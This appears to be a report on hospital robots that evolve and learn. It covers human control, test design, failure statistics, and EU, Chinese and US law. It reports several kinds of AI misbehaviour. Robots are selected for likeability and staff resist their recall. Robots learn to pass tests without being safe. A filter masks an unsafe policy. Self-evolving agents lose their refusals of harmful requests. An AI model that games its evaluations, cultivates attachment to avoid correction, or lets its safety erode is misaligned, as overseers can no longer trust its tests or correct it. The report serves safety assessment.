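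This could happen through an ordinary staff survey. Suppose nurses rate the hospital's robots from 1 to 5, and the maker breeds from those with the highest averages. One robot has a mutation that makes it chirp when someone walks past. It delivers no faster than the others, but its average rating is 4.5 and theirs is 4.2. The breeding program passes on the chirp, and after some generations every robot has it. If the maker then recalls a faulty batch, a ward may ask to keep its favourite robot.

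Dropping the survey would reduce the effect but not remove it. Staff might still charge a likeable robot first and report its faults less often, so it would make more deliveries and score higher for them too. The hospital should decide in advance which faults will lead to a recall, and give the halt switch to someone who doesn't work alongside the robots.

### Track and trace

Nobody can steer evolution directly, so Eiben and colleagues ask whether people can have meaningful human control over it. They use Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, which has two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to follow human interests and values. Tracing requires that the behaviour can be linked to at least one person who understands both how the process works and its moral significance. Eiben and colleagues add that people should be able to monitor the evolution's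 progress.

They judge that their controls largely satisfy the tracking condition. The centre would show the number and kinds of robots, forecasts would show how the population was likely to change, and people could use the halt switch if that change would be harmful. This judgement seems generous, since they consider the forecasting system out of reach. Counting robots also doesn't show whether the robots are serving anyone's interests.

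They say the tracing condition is the one that is unmet, because nobody understands well enough how the evolutionary process unfolds. Suppose the 212th hospital robot wedges a fire door open. The centre's records show who its parents were, which numbers in its genotype mutated, and how each ancestor scored. An engineer might discover that a wider gripper appeared four generations earlier, but that wouldn't explain why the wider gripper and an inherited controller together led to wedging doors. People designed the code and the mutation rules, but it's unclear how far they are responsible for effects several generations later, so there may be a responsibility gap.

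Eiben and colleagues hope that studying evolving robots will provide the missing understanding. Until then, the maker could slow evolution down to a pace that people can follow. If an engineer needs a full day to work out how a new robot behaves and why, a centre that makes two robots a day needs at least two engineers. A robot that the engineers can't explain shouldn't leave the centre.

### Whether evolved robots deserve moral consideration

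Eiben and colleagues also ask whether people might owe something to the robots. They give two reasons people could come to think so. First, the robots would reproduce, which biologists treat as a crucial difference between living and non-living things, and would move and consume energy as animals do. Second, they would be products of evolution, not just of human design. People who saw them as a form of life might feel obligations towards them like those they feel towards whales or dogs, and might demand protection for the whole population. They could then see using the halt switch as killing, and their moral objections would weaken human control.

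Robots that reproduce and evolve are still machines, and neither reproduction nor an evolutionary origin gives a thing moral standing. Bacteria reproduce and evolve, and doctors kill them with antibiotics without hesitation. Engineers have used artificial evolution to design antennas, and nobody objects to switching those off. A mule usually can't reproduce, but it's still wrong to beat one because it can suffer. Nothing about copying a genotype or assembling a body from printed parts suggests that a robot can suffer.

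This reply is convincing for any robot that engineers have built so far. It would be weaker if evolution produced a robot with something like pain. That could happen without anyone intending it, because a strong internal signal to avoid damage would probably help a robot survive. But we couldn't tell from the robot's ancestry whether such a signal involved any feeling.

Even someone who believed that the robots mattered morally could accept a halt switch on a reproduction centre. The switch stops new robots from being built but leaves existing ones running, so using it is more like ending a breeding programme than killing animals. The centre can also keep every genotype on file and start again later. Switching off individual robots would be harder to defend on that view, though people put down dangerous dogs, which can clearly suffer.

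## Testing the limits on a robot that keeps changing

The hospital robot now has a speed cap, a distance filter and a list of goals it may not adopt. These limits depend on facts about the robot, such as how quickly it can brake, and a night's practice can change those facts. The hospital has to find out whether the limits work and how long the answer will stay true.

### Designing the test

Take the rule that the robot must stay half a metre from people. Testing it involves six steps:

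1. State the limit in measurable terms, for example "no part of the robot or its load comes within 0.5 metres of a person while the robot is moving". A separate camera should measure the distance, because a faulty sensor on the robot would hide the failures it caused.
2. Choose the situations, including some that the designers did not think of.
3. Run the test in simulation, then on the real robot.
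4. Set the pass mark before the first trial.
5. Record every trial, including those that a person cut short.
6. List the changes to the robot or its surroundings that will require a new test.

For step 2, the hospital can start from ordinary deliveries and past accidents, then vary the load, the floor and the way people move. Tsai and colleagues propose using software to generate many of these variations. It would alter realistic cases, keep the alterations that bring the robot closer to causing harm, and alter those again. This search might find a combination that people listing tests by hand could easily miss, such as a towed trolley, a wet floor and a patient bending down. They also want some tests to start with conditions left by the previous task, such as a contaminated gripper, because tests that always start clean don't show how the robot handles problems it has created.

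The developers should not see all the test situations in advance, or the robot may learn to pass the test without being safe, as Ofria's digital organisms did. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, calls for an independent evaluation that the robot cannot read or train on.

A test should also distinguish a robot that refuses to do harm from one that is too clumsy to cause it. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs each harmful task with a harmless one that needs the same movements, such as pushing an object into a power socket and into an ordinary slot. It also records whether the robot reaches the point where harm is imminent. In the simulated socket task, counting only completed harm would have made the more dangerous of two models look safer. That model completed the harmful action slightly less often than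 the other (34% against 36%) but reached the point of imminent harm more often (62% against 46%).

Some situations are too dangerous to stage. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Embodied AI* that it is unethical to test whether a robot will injure people, and that simulators are poor at reproducing rare accidents. Hardware tests therefore need substitutes, such as a padded dummy for the patient and cold water for the tea. Simulation can still help testers choose what to check on the real robot. *Physical AI* describes a simulator whose success rates for six versions of a robot policy had a correlation of 0.92 with real ones, though that agreement may not extend to other policies or tasks.

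*ROBOGATE* (2026) offers a model for the pass mark. A robot arm passes only if it grasps at least 92% of objects, drops no more than 3%, never collides with anything, and stays within set limits on time and missed grasps. Because the arm must meet all five conditions, it can't make up for a collision by working faster. The hospital should score usefulness separately, since a robot that never moves would also stay within the limit.

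### What a clean record proves

A record of no collisions means little without the number of trials. If a robot fails in a fraction *p* of independent trials, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a robot that fails 1% of the time, the chance of 300 clean trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 300 clean trials, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. After *n* clean trials, the exact 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n*.

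| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures the bound allows at 1,000 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139 a day |
| 60 | 4.9% | 49 a day |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 1.1 million | 0.0003% | 1 a year |

The true failure rate may be much lower, but the trials can't show that. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), researchers often evaluate robot arms with only 10 to 60 trials. One failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and the team would need about 475 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%.

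The last row of the table represents three years of failure-free work at the robot's normal pace, so testing alone can't establish that a severe accident is rare enough. For those accidents, the hospital has to rely on limits that make the harm mild or physically impossible, such as weak motors, whose force an engineer can measure in an afternoon.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the team runs 30 trials in each of ten places, and whether the robot fails depends only on the place, then the 300 trials count as only ten, and the bound is 26%.

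Trials that a program picked for their difficulty can't go straight into the formula either, because they don't represent a normal day. They first need weighting by how often each situation occurs. If people step backwards into the robot's path in one encounter in 1,000, and the robot fails 10% of those tests, this situation adds 0.01 percentage points to its overall failure rate, or on average one failure every ten days at 1,000 encounters a day.

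Repeating the test until the robot passes also undermines it. A robot that fails 1% of trials has a 5% chance of passing a 300-trial test by luck. If its developers make 20 changes, none of which helps, and test after each one, there is a 64% chance that at least one version will pass.

Better measurements can reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that testers who score how well each attempt went can establish a difference between two policies in 18 trials, when it would take 80 if they recorded only pass or fail. Combining real trials with matching simulated ones saves up to a quarter of the hardware trials, but only if the simulated results track the real ones. Measuring the robot's closest approach to the dummy in centimetres would quickly show whether a new version was worse than the old one, but it wouldn't prove that failures are rare.

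### When the result lapses

A bound applies to one version of the robot in one mix of situations. For example, a robot might always detect people who are standing but miss 10% of those in wheelchairs. In a corridor where one person in 100 uses a wheelchair, it would miss 0.1% of people. On a rehabilitation ward where half the people use one, the unchanged robot would miss 5%.

Learning causes the same problem even when the corridor doesn't change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software, and that frequent updates can make the necessary testing infeasible. The hospital robot's learning produces a new version of its software every night.

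Engineers can sometimes carry over part of the old evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. Given 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, and some prior confidence in the car, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replaced about 120 summer ones. But this method requires the car itself to stay the same. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites methods for vehicles that do change, but some of them assume that the change was an improvement, and the hospital can't assume that a robot improved just because it practiced unsupervised overnight.

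The hospital should therefore decide in advance which changes cancel which results. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the policy, sensors, monitor and backup controller together, because a change to one can invalidate another. For the hospital robot, the list might look like this:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new skill or an updated policy | Every limit the skill could affect, in old situations as well as new ones |
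| A heavier or different load | Braking distance, the stop function and the distance filter |
| A new or repositioned sensor | Detection of people, and reaction time |
| A change to the filter or backup controller | The whole chain from detection to a safe stop |
| New stored experience | Whether the robot still refuses harmful requests |
| A new area or group of people | The limits in the mix of situations found there |

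### Evidence that safety decays

Li and colleagues' May 2026 survey of more than 500 papers warns that self-modifying machines can lose their safe habits. Its main evidence comes from software agents. It also cites robots that taught themselves skills beyond their training data, but that work shows growing ability and doesn't measure a loss of safety.

In the central study, *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through software repairs for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. With those strategies added to its instructions, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and the success rate of harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In another experiment, two language models trained themselves for 200 steps on coding tasks of their own making. Shao and colleagues checked the models' safety every ten steps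 and found that it gradually declined.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested seven language models on simulated household tasks, a setting closer to robotics. Each model collected experience from harmless tasks only, then received a separate set of harmful instructions. All seven carried out more of these instructions than they did without that experience. The smallest rise was from 25.3% to 28.6%, and the largest was from 24.5% to 36.4%.

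The saved experience made the instructions longer, which might have explained the change. Zhao and colleagues checked this by replacing the experience with padding of the same length. In the five models they tested this way, the rates stayed near or below their original levels. The likely cause is that the saved experience described how to complete tasks but not when to stop. When the researchers added examples of refusing, the models became safer but also turned down harmless requests.

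Chen and colleagues tested a physical robot arm, though people, not the arm, directed its training. They trained a policy on harmless tasks and then ran 100 trials of each instruction. The arm completed 46.0% of the harmless tasks and 39.6% of the matching harmful ones. It handed a dangerous object to a soft mannequin representing a baby in 82 of 100 trials. After the team added examples of refusal to the training, the arm completed 0.4% of the harmful tasks and 47.4% of the harmless ones. The physical trials don't show that safety decayed, because the team had no earlier, safer version of the arm for comparison. In simulation, however, harmful completions rose along with skill as training went on.

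Learned limits can also fail when the task changes. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) describes a simulated robot that had learned to respect a safety limit while operating a tap. It broke the limit again when it switched to pressing a button, and once more when the button task came back later. A version designed to preserve earlier learning avoided this.

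None of these studies followed a physical robot through months of its own learning, so the hospital can't use them to predict how fast its robot's safety might decline. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a 1% loss of safety per generation, too small for most checks to detect, compounds to a loss of about 40% after 50 generations (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). That figure is calculated, not measured, but it gives the hospital a good reason to compare each new version with the first approved one as well as with last night's.

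### Freezing, confining or re-testing

The simplest response is to freeze the robot's learning before it starts work, so that one test covers every robot running that version. The robot's memory has to be frozen too. The models that Zhao and colleagues tested became less safe even though their internal settings never changed, because saved experience altered what they did. But a frozen robot can't adapt to new beds or packaging, and its limits can go out of date. In simulations of cars merging onto a motorway, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) found fewer violations with limits that adapted to conditions than with fixed ones, though adaptive limits add another changing part that has to be tested.

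A second response lets the robot learn inside a range that engineers have already tested. *SafeAdapt* (2026) does this by calculating a set of policy settings that all keep the original task safe, then moving any update that falls outside the set back into it. In two small grid-world games, it was the only method in the comparison that kept the original task perfectly safe. The guarantee doesn't cover the new task, and the results suggest that the robot may have less room to learn in larger worlds.

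The hospital could use a cruder version, in which engineers test the robot with loads of up to 20 kg at speeds of up to half a metre per second, and a separate processor blocks anything beyond those limits. The robot could then never learn to move a heavier trolley, even if that would be useful. The engineers would also have to test between the extremes, since a half-full water container may slosh more than a full one.

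Re-testing after each update allows the most learning but takes the most time. *Physical AI* describes an automated test cell that runs about 850 drawer trials a day with three human interventions. At that rate, 300 trials take eight and a half hours and 3,000 take three and a half days, so a robot that learns every night would change before it could finish the longer test. Each round of testing also risks an accident, and Zhou and colleagues note that the chance of at least one over many rounds can be as high as the sum of the chances for each round. If a round has up to a 0.1% chance of injuring someone, testing monthly for a year has up to a 1.2% chance, and testing nightly has up to a 36.5% chance.

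The hospital can choose a different response for each part of the building. Zhou and colleagues distinguish accepting an update, so that later learning builds on it, from releasing it for physical use. In the locked training room, the robot can accept every improvement. In the corridor, it can practise within the tested range of loads and speeds. On the ward, it should run the last approved version, with its learning switched off. Once a month, the engineers can test what it has learned and release a new version if it passes. This delays useful skills by up to a month, and the robot must reliably load the right version when it changes rooms.

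### What engineers can prove

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system obeys a rule in every case its model covers, whereas a test shows only that the system obeyed in the cases tried. Verification works well for a small decision layer, such as a program that decides whether the robot may practise based on its location (training room, corridor or ward), whether a person is near, and whether the stop button is on. These inputs have 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, and a computer can check all of them to confirm that the program never permits practice on the ward. Engineers can also prove rules about sequences, for example that after an emergency stop the robot never moves until a person resets it.

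The proof assumes that the inputs are true. If the robot is on the ward but its location software reports that it is in the corridor, the program will permit practice and the proof will still be correct. Robots usually use a learned model to recognise a ward or a patient. Nobody can write down exactly which camera images show a patient, so engineers can't prove that a robot will recognise every one. They can sometimes prove narrower facts about a learned policy, as *SafeAdapt* does in its grid worlds.

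*Physical AI* describes RoboGuard, a system that combines the two kinds of component. A language model turns general safety rules into precise ones for the current scene, and a logical procedure then corrects any plan that breaks them. In tests, RoboGuard cut the success rate of attacks on the robot's planner from 92.3% to 2.3%. As with CORE, the weak point is interpretation, because if the language model overlooks a person, the plan may still lead the robot into them.

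Updates can also invalidate proofs. Zhou and colleagues describe a 2019 method that revises a controller and its proof together, then discards any candidate model of the world that conflicts with what happens in operation. Its guarantee holds only if an accurate model remains among the candidates, and it doesn't cover arbitrary changes to how a robot learns.

### Watching for drift after release

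Sinha and colleagues argue that evaluation should continue after release and should grade failures by severity. This requires a data recorder on the robot. Each entry should include the software version, the load, the sensor readings, any human intervention, and both the command the policy proposed and the one the robot carried out. Zhou and colleagues warn that without the proposed commands, a filter that keeps correcting an unsafe policy can make the policy look safe. Human help can also hide failures, as when a nurse catches a sliding tray but the log records only a completed delivery.

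Frequent small events reveal drift sooner than accidents do. If the filter usually corrects 20 commands in every 1,000 and one day corrects 40, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the hospital has a warning within a day. If accidents doubled from one every 100 days to one every 50, staff might need months to notice. Other signs to watch for are:

- a shrinking average distance between the robot and the people it passes
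- longer stopping distances with the same load
- more frequent use of a skill that nobody has reviewed
- fewer refusals when engineers repeat a fixed set of harmful requests
- a sudden fall in alarms or calls for help

A robot may trigger fewer alarms because it has improved, because someone raised the threshold to reduce interruptions, or because an update changed the signals that the alarm depends on. An engineer can check whether the current alarm still detects known failures by replaying old recordings of them through it.

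When a warning appears, the hospital should return the robot to its last approved version and find the cause before it practises again. Restoring old software won't repair worn brakes, so the engineers should measure the stopping distance again before the robot goes back to the ward.

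## What the law requires of robots that learn

So far the hospital has chosen its robot's limits itself. If it is in an EU country, the law will set some of them from 20 January 2027, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. The regulation sets the health and safety requirements that a machine must meet before a manufacturer may sell it. It does not use "robot" as a legal category, but Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, shows that its definition of machinery covers robots unless a specific exclusion applies. It excludes machines built specially for research and meant for temporary use in laboratories, which probably include many of the experimental robots that set their own goals. It also excludes many household appliances, but neither exclusion applies to a delivery robot working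 in a hospital.

In a non-binding resolution of 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law for the robotics and AI foreseeable over the next 10 to 15 years. The resolution defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out without outside control. The Commission responded piecemeal, and Mahler calls the Machinery Regulation a limited and conservative fulfilment of what Parliament had in mind. Under the regulation, a mobile machine is autonomous if it performs its essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement, so a cart that follows the same route every day can qualify even if it makes no decisions.

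The more relevant rules concern machines with "self-evolving behaviour". The regulation doesn't define this term, though Mahler thinks we can reasonably infer that it includes machine learning.

### The "defined task and movement space"

The technical requirements are in Annex III, and section 1.2.1 deals with control systems. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, its control system must not make it act beyond its "defined task and movement space". A manufacturer can draw the movement space on a map, but the task is harder to define because the regulation doesn't specify who defines it or how precisely.

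Mahler points out that users usually decide what a robot does and where, and that they keep changing both. A software update or a new gripper can also extend the robot's purpose. The limits therefore have to be adjustable, and Mahler leaves the details to future technical standards.

Other parts of the regulation partly answer this question. Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must assess its risks, starting with the machine's limits, which include its intended use and any easily foreseeable misuse. The instructions for an autonomous mobile machine must also describe where it should travel and work. So the manufacturer seems to set the limits, and the hospital can change the robot's tasks within them. If the limit is "carry loads of up to 20 kg between wards", nurses can have the robot carry tea one day and linen the next, but they can't send it to the car park for a wheelchair.

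Whether open-ended learning can comply depends on how the manufacturer words the task. Suppose the robot discovers that drawers open:

| Task as the manufacturer defines it | May the robot practise opening drawers? |
|---|---|
| "Deliver medicines, samples and linen" | No |
| "Learn whatever may be useful in a hospital" | Yes, along with almost anything else |
| "Make deliveries, and practise with listed objects in the training room" | Only if drawers are on the list |

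Only the definition with a list permits learning and still limits it. Defining the task as "whatever may be useful" also fits badly with the risk assessment, which must include hazards foreseeable as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. A manufacturer could reply that it has to assess only foreseeable hazards, so it isn't at fault if the robot learns something nobody expected. But the manufacturer would then struggle to argue that the unexpected skill was part of the defined task.

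A robot can therefore keep learning for years within a fixed set of objects, forces and places. Fully open-ended learning, with no assigned task, looks incompatible with the rule unless the authorities accept a definition so loose that the rule has no effect.

The rule still allows some learning, because it restricts only what the robot does. The robot could learn to open drawers in simulation and wait for the manufacturer to extend its task before touching a real one. That would suit Zhang and colleagues' system better than H-GRAIL, which finds its goals by moving real objects around.

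Section 1.2.1 also prohibits changes to a machine's settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine makes itself and changes made while it is learning. On a narrow reading, this protects only safety functions such as the speed cap. On a broad reading, every update to a learned policy changes the machine's rules, so the manufacturer must show that no update could be hazardous. The text supports both readings because it states the prohibition once alongside the limits of safety functions and again without mentioning them. Testing could never satisfy the broad reading for a robot that changes every night. A manufacturer could come much closer to satisfying it by putting limits outside the learned part, such as weak motors and a fixed distance filter.

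The regulation also makes an exception for objectives that the state of the art puts out of reach, but the manufacturer must still get as close to them as possible. A list of permitted objects would define an open-ended learner's task well enough, so a company would have a poor case if it claimed the exception because nobody can yet define that task.

### Records, correction and supervision

A self-evolving machine must be able to record data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for a year. If the hospital robot's filter checks ten commands a second for 20 hours a day, it makes about 263 million decisions a year. At 100 bytes each, the records would take up 26 gigabytes, which is small enough to fit on a memory card.

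A bigger problem is that the law requires a record of safety decisions but not of the choice of goals, so the log might record that the filter slowed the robot beside bed 4 but not why the robot had gone there. The record's only legal purpose is to prove to a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine meets the requirements. Mahler expects disputes over who else may use such data after an accident, and notes that data protection law limits how long anyone may keep personal data. A hospital that wants a record of its robot's goals should require one in the purchase contract.

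People must also be able to correct the machine "at all times" to keep it safe, but the regulation doesn't specify how. For a learned policy, the surest correction is to restore the last approved version, because the robot may keep a skill even after the goal is deleted from its store. Where relevant, the machine must also be able to tell its operators what it is going to do and why. A goal stored as an image of an open bag would hardly meet that requirement, though the written drives that Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues generate from conversation would come closer.

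Autonomous mobile machines must, where relevant, have a supervisory function that sends a person information and alerts from a distance. The supervisor may use it only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see the area directly or by camera. Read literally, this would disable the remote stop whenever the camera failed, but the emergency stop must work at all times, so someone beside the robot could still halt it.

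If the supervisory function is off, the machine must not be able to operate. But the regulation describes the surveillance as "non permanent", and Mahler notes that it doesn't specify when a person has to supervise or how an organisation should staff the job. The hospital could comply with a night porter who carries an alarm and takes ten minutes to respond. The porter couldn't protect a patient whom the robot will reach in four seconds, so the regulation also requires the control system to perform its safety functions by itself.

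An autonomous mobile machine must either work in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, or detect nearby people, animals and obstacles. It must do both if the risk assessment shows that both are needed. Mahler suggests enclosed zones for transport robots in a hospital's pharmacy or laboratory wing, and detection for robots in corridors and waiting rooms.

### Who checks the robot before sale

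Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a machine meets the requirements. The manufacturer can then attach the CE mark and sell the machine anywhere in the EU. Manufacturers assess most machines themselves, but for certain categories they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to do these checks.

Two of those categories concern machine learning. One is for safety components whose behaviour is self-evolving and which use machine learning to ensure a safety function. The other is for machines with such a system built in. A safety function is one that serves to remove or reduce a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. Stopping for a patient is a safety function, but deciding to practise with drawers isn't. The result depends on where in the robot the learning takes place:

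| Design | Who must assess it |
|---|---|
| A learning system detects people and stops the robot | A notified body for the detection system, the manufacturer for everything else |
| A laser scanner and fixed code stop the robot, which learns its own goals | The manufacturer alone |
| The same robot with a learning filter that avoids spills | A notified body for the filter, if the manufacturer relies on it to reduce a risk |

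If a robot's safety system is conventional, no outsider has to examine the robot before sale, even if it can invent new goals every night. Even when a notified body is involved, it has to assess the machine "in respect only of those systems" that use learning for safety. The law doesn't require anyone independent to examine how the robot chooses its goals in any of the three designs.

The categories also create a bad incentive. A company that makes its robot safer by adding a learning filter on top of a scanner faces more paperwork, whereas a company that leaves the filter out can keep assessing its own product. A company might also try to avoid the notified body by training a person detector, freezing it before sale and arguing that its behaviour no longer evolves, though the regulation doesn't settle whether that works.

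One argument for the present arrangement is that if a fixed safety system prevents harm whatever the robot is trying to do, an independent review of the robot's goals would add expense and little protection. The conventional parts may also be checked separately. Devices that detect people, for example, are on another list, and their manufacturers can assess them without outside review only if they follow European standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

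But this defence assumes that the safety system covers every serious hazard, and the manufacturer makes that judgement in its own risk assessment. A scanner that keeps the robot half a metre from people does not protect anyone from a drawer of scalpels left open. An outside reviewer could ask whether the assessment had considered that hazard.

The Commission could close the gap without a new law, because it has the power to add categories to the list. A category qualifies for compulsory outside assessment if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets one further condition, such as uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Robots that set their own goals would plausibly meet that condition. But the Commission must also consider accident data, which is scarce because hardly any of these robots have left the laboratory.

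Whoever makes a "substantial modification" to a machine after sale takes on the manufacturer's duties. A change counts only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk. It must also call for new protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or for measures to keep the machine stable or strong. A hospital would probably take on these duties if it fitted a longer arm to a robot and then needed a counterweight. The law is much less clear about a robot that teaches itself to tow a heavy trolley, because the manufacturer planned for the robot to learn but did not plan this skill, and no person made the change.

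### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Until July 2026, some robots that learn were due to come under two EU laws, the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes extra requirements on "high-risk" systems. Mahler explained in 2024 that a safety component in a machine would count as high-risk if the Machinery Regulation required outside assessment. An emergency stop that used machine learning would have had to satisfy both laws.

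The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of this overlap. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 in favour, with 174 abstentions. KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, says in its summary *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change for machinery came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

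The Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. It moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements no longer apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's provisions on matters such as human oversight, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. It will do this through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts itself but which Parliament or the member states' governments can block.

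| Date | What applies to a learning robot |
|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | The 2006 Machinery Directive |
| From 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including the rule on task and movement space |
| From 2 December 2027 | Also the AI Act's rules for listed high-risk uses, if software on the robot has such a use |
| By 2 August 2028 | Also the Commission's new AI requirements for machinery |

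For up to 18 months, a learning safety system will need a notified body and must meet the current Annex III, but not the additional AI requirements. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, describes the regulation as now the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

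Other software on a robot can still come directly under the AI Act. Mahler's example is emotion recognition in the workplace, which the Act prohibits except for medical or safety purposes. This could affect Rolf and Crook's proposal that robots learn from people's reactions. A hospital robot that worked out from nurses' faces whether they approved of its behaviour might be illegal, but one that learned from nurses pressing "good" and "bad" buttons would avoid the problem.

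The new requirements will probably not close the gap in outside assessment. They will cover AI systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk because of their role in a machine, and according to Mahler, a system gets that classification only if outside assessment is compulsory. The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks, or if its failure endangers people or property. Under the explanatory text, AI meant only for automation or convenience has no safety function, which would seem to exclude a program that picks practice goals. Such a program might still qualify as a safety component because its failure could endanger someone, but it wouldn't be classified as high-risk unless outside assessment were compulsory.

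Mahler accepted that the Machinery Regulation covers safety but not fundamental rights such as privacy, because the AI Act would cover those. That reassurance is also weaker now for AI that is part of a machine's safety system. Much now depends on what the Commission writes, and the Omnibus instructs it to add "health and safety requirements".

### Which standards exist

The regulation sets objectives and leaves the engineering details to technical standards. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, authorities presume the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. Mahler counted 1,315 such standards under the old directive in early 2024.

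For humanoid and legged robots the shelf is nearly empty. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarises a guide that checked five texts from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and found none of them published. As of September 2026, the position was:

- ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance, was a draft with no publication date. It is the text most likely to cover a humanoid that walks around a factory.
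- The new edition of ISO 13482, for service robots, was in the final stage of approval. The edition of 2014 remained the published one.
- Texts on legged movement and on data for humanoid robots were still in preparation.

Manufacturers can sell a robot without a harmonised standard, but they have to make the case for its safety themselves. The hospital robot has wheels, so the missing standards on walking don't affect it. It does need a standard that explains how to define a task for a machine that learns, which Mahler still left to future work in 2024.

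### China and the United States

China published two different measures within three days. One, issued by its science ministry on 30 November 2026, sets ethics guidelines for the research and development of intelligent robots. Its provisions on robots that keep learning are closer to a limit on autonomy than anything in the EU text. According to *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (温, 2026), the behaviour of these robots must stay within what people can supervise and interrupt. Developers should decide where the robot's authority ends and human supervision begins, and specify when a person must confirm what the robot does. The Machinery Regulation has no general requirement for such confirmation.

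刘 (2026), in *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*, says developers should also repeat the risk assessment after a major technical update, an added function, an increase in autonomy or a change of setting. That is sensible for a robot that changes twice a year, but if every skill learned overnight counts as an added function, the hospital robot's developers would have to reassess it every morning.

The guidelines are also advisory. 谷 (2026), in *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力*, describes them as a reference for research institutions and researchers. They cover more than autonomy. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that, under the guidelines, robots should carry markers identifying them as robots, and developers should guard against emotional manipulation of children, the elderly and people with disabilities.

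The other measure would be binding but has little to do with autonomy. On 2 December the industry ministry announced plans for a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, make clear that the consultation, from 3 to 9 December, is about the plan to write the standard, so manufacturers have no final rules to follow yet. The intended rules would:

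- limit excessive emotional companionship and prohibit robots from encouraging emotional dependence
- require a one-touch switch that turns off a robot's emotional mode
- require the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact
- make robots keep reminding people that they are robots
- give each robot a unique code that nobody can alter
- protect personal data, including by destroying it when a robot is scrapped

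A companion robot could meet every item on this list while choosing all of its own goals. The ministry is planning eight other mandatory standards, some of which may matter more for physical safety. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) lists mechanical safety and data recording among them. The ministry had already proposed at least 100 standards for humanoids by 2028, including a common method for grading their capabilities, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Regulators could one day tie limits on autonomy to these grades.

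In the United States, foreign supply has been a prominent concern. In September 2025, the Commerce Department opened an investigation into whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. Peggy Johnson, who runs the American humanoid manufacturer Agility Robotics, wants the country to depend less on imported parts, especially the permanent magnets in motors. Le Fil Robotique reports that McKinsey estimates China has 90% of the world's capacity to produce these magnets. Johnson also favours voluntary, industry-led standards over binding rules. Her company would benefit from both policies, and neither would legally limit what a robot may decide.

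| Measure | Status | Limit on autonomy | Emotional dependence | Identification | Foreign supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding from January 2027 | Actions must stay within a defined task and space | No | Of safety software | No |
| Chinese research guidelines | Advisory | Supervision and confirmation points | Yes | Visible markers | No |
| Planned Chinese humanoid standard | Consultation on the plan | None announced | Yes | Reminders and a unique code | No |
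| US import investigation | Opened in 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Johnson's proposals | One company's position | Voluntary standards only | No | No | Yes |

### The hospital robot under the EU rules

If the hospital is shopping for its robot in March 2027, it should first check which law the manufacturer's declaration of conformity cites. Dealers can still sell robots that the manufacturer put on the market under the old directive before 20 January, so the hospital could buy a new machine that isn't covered by the rule on task and movement space.

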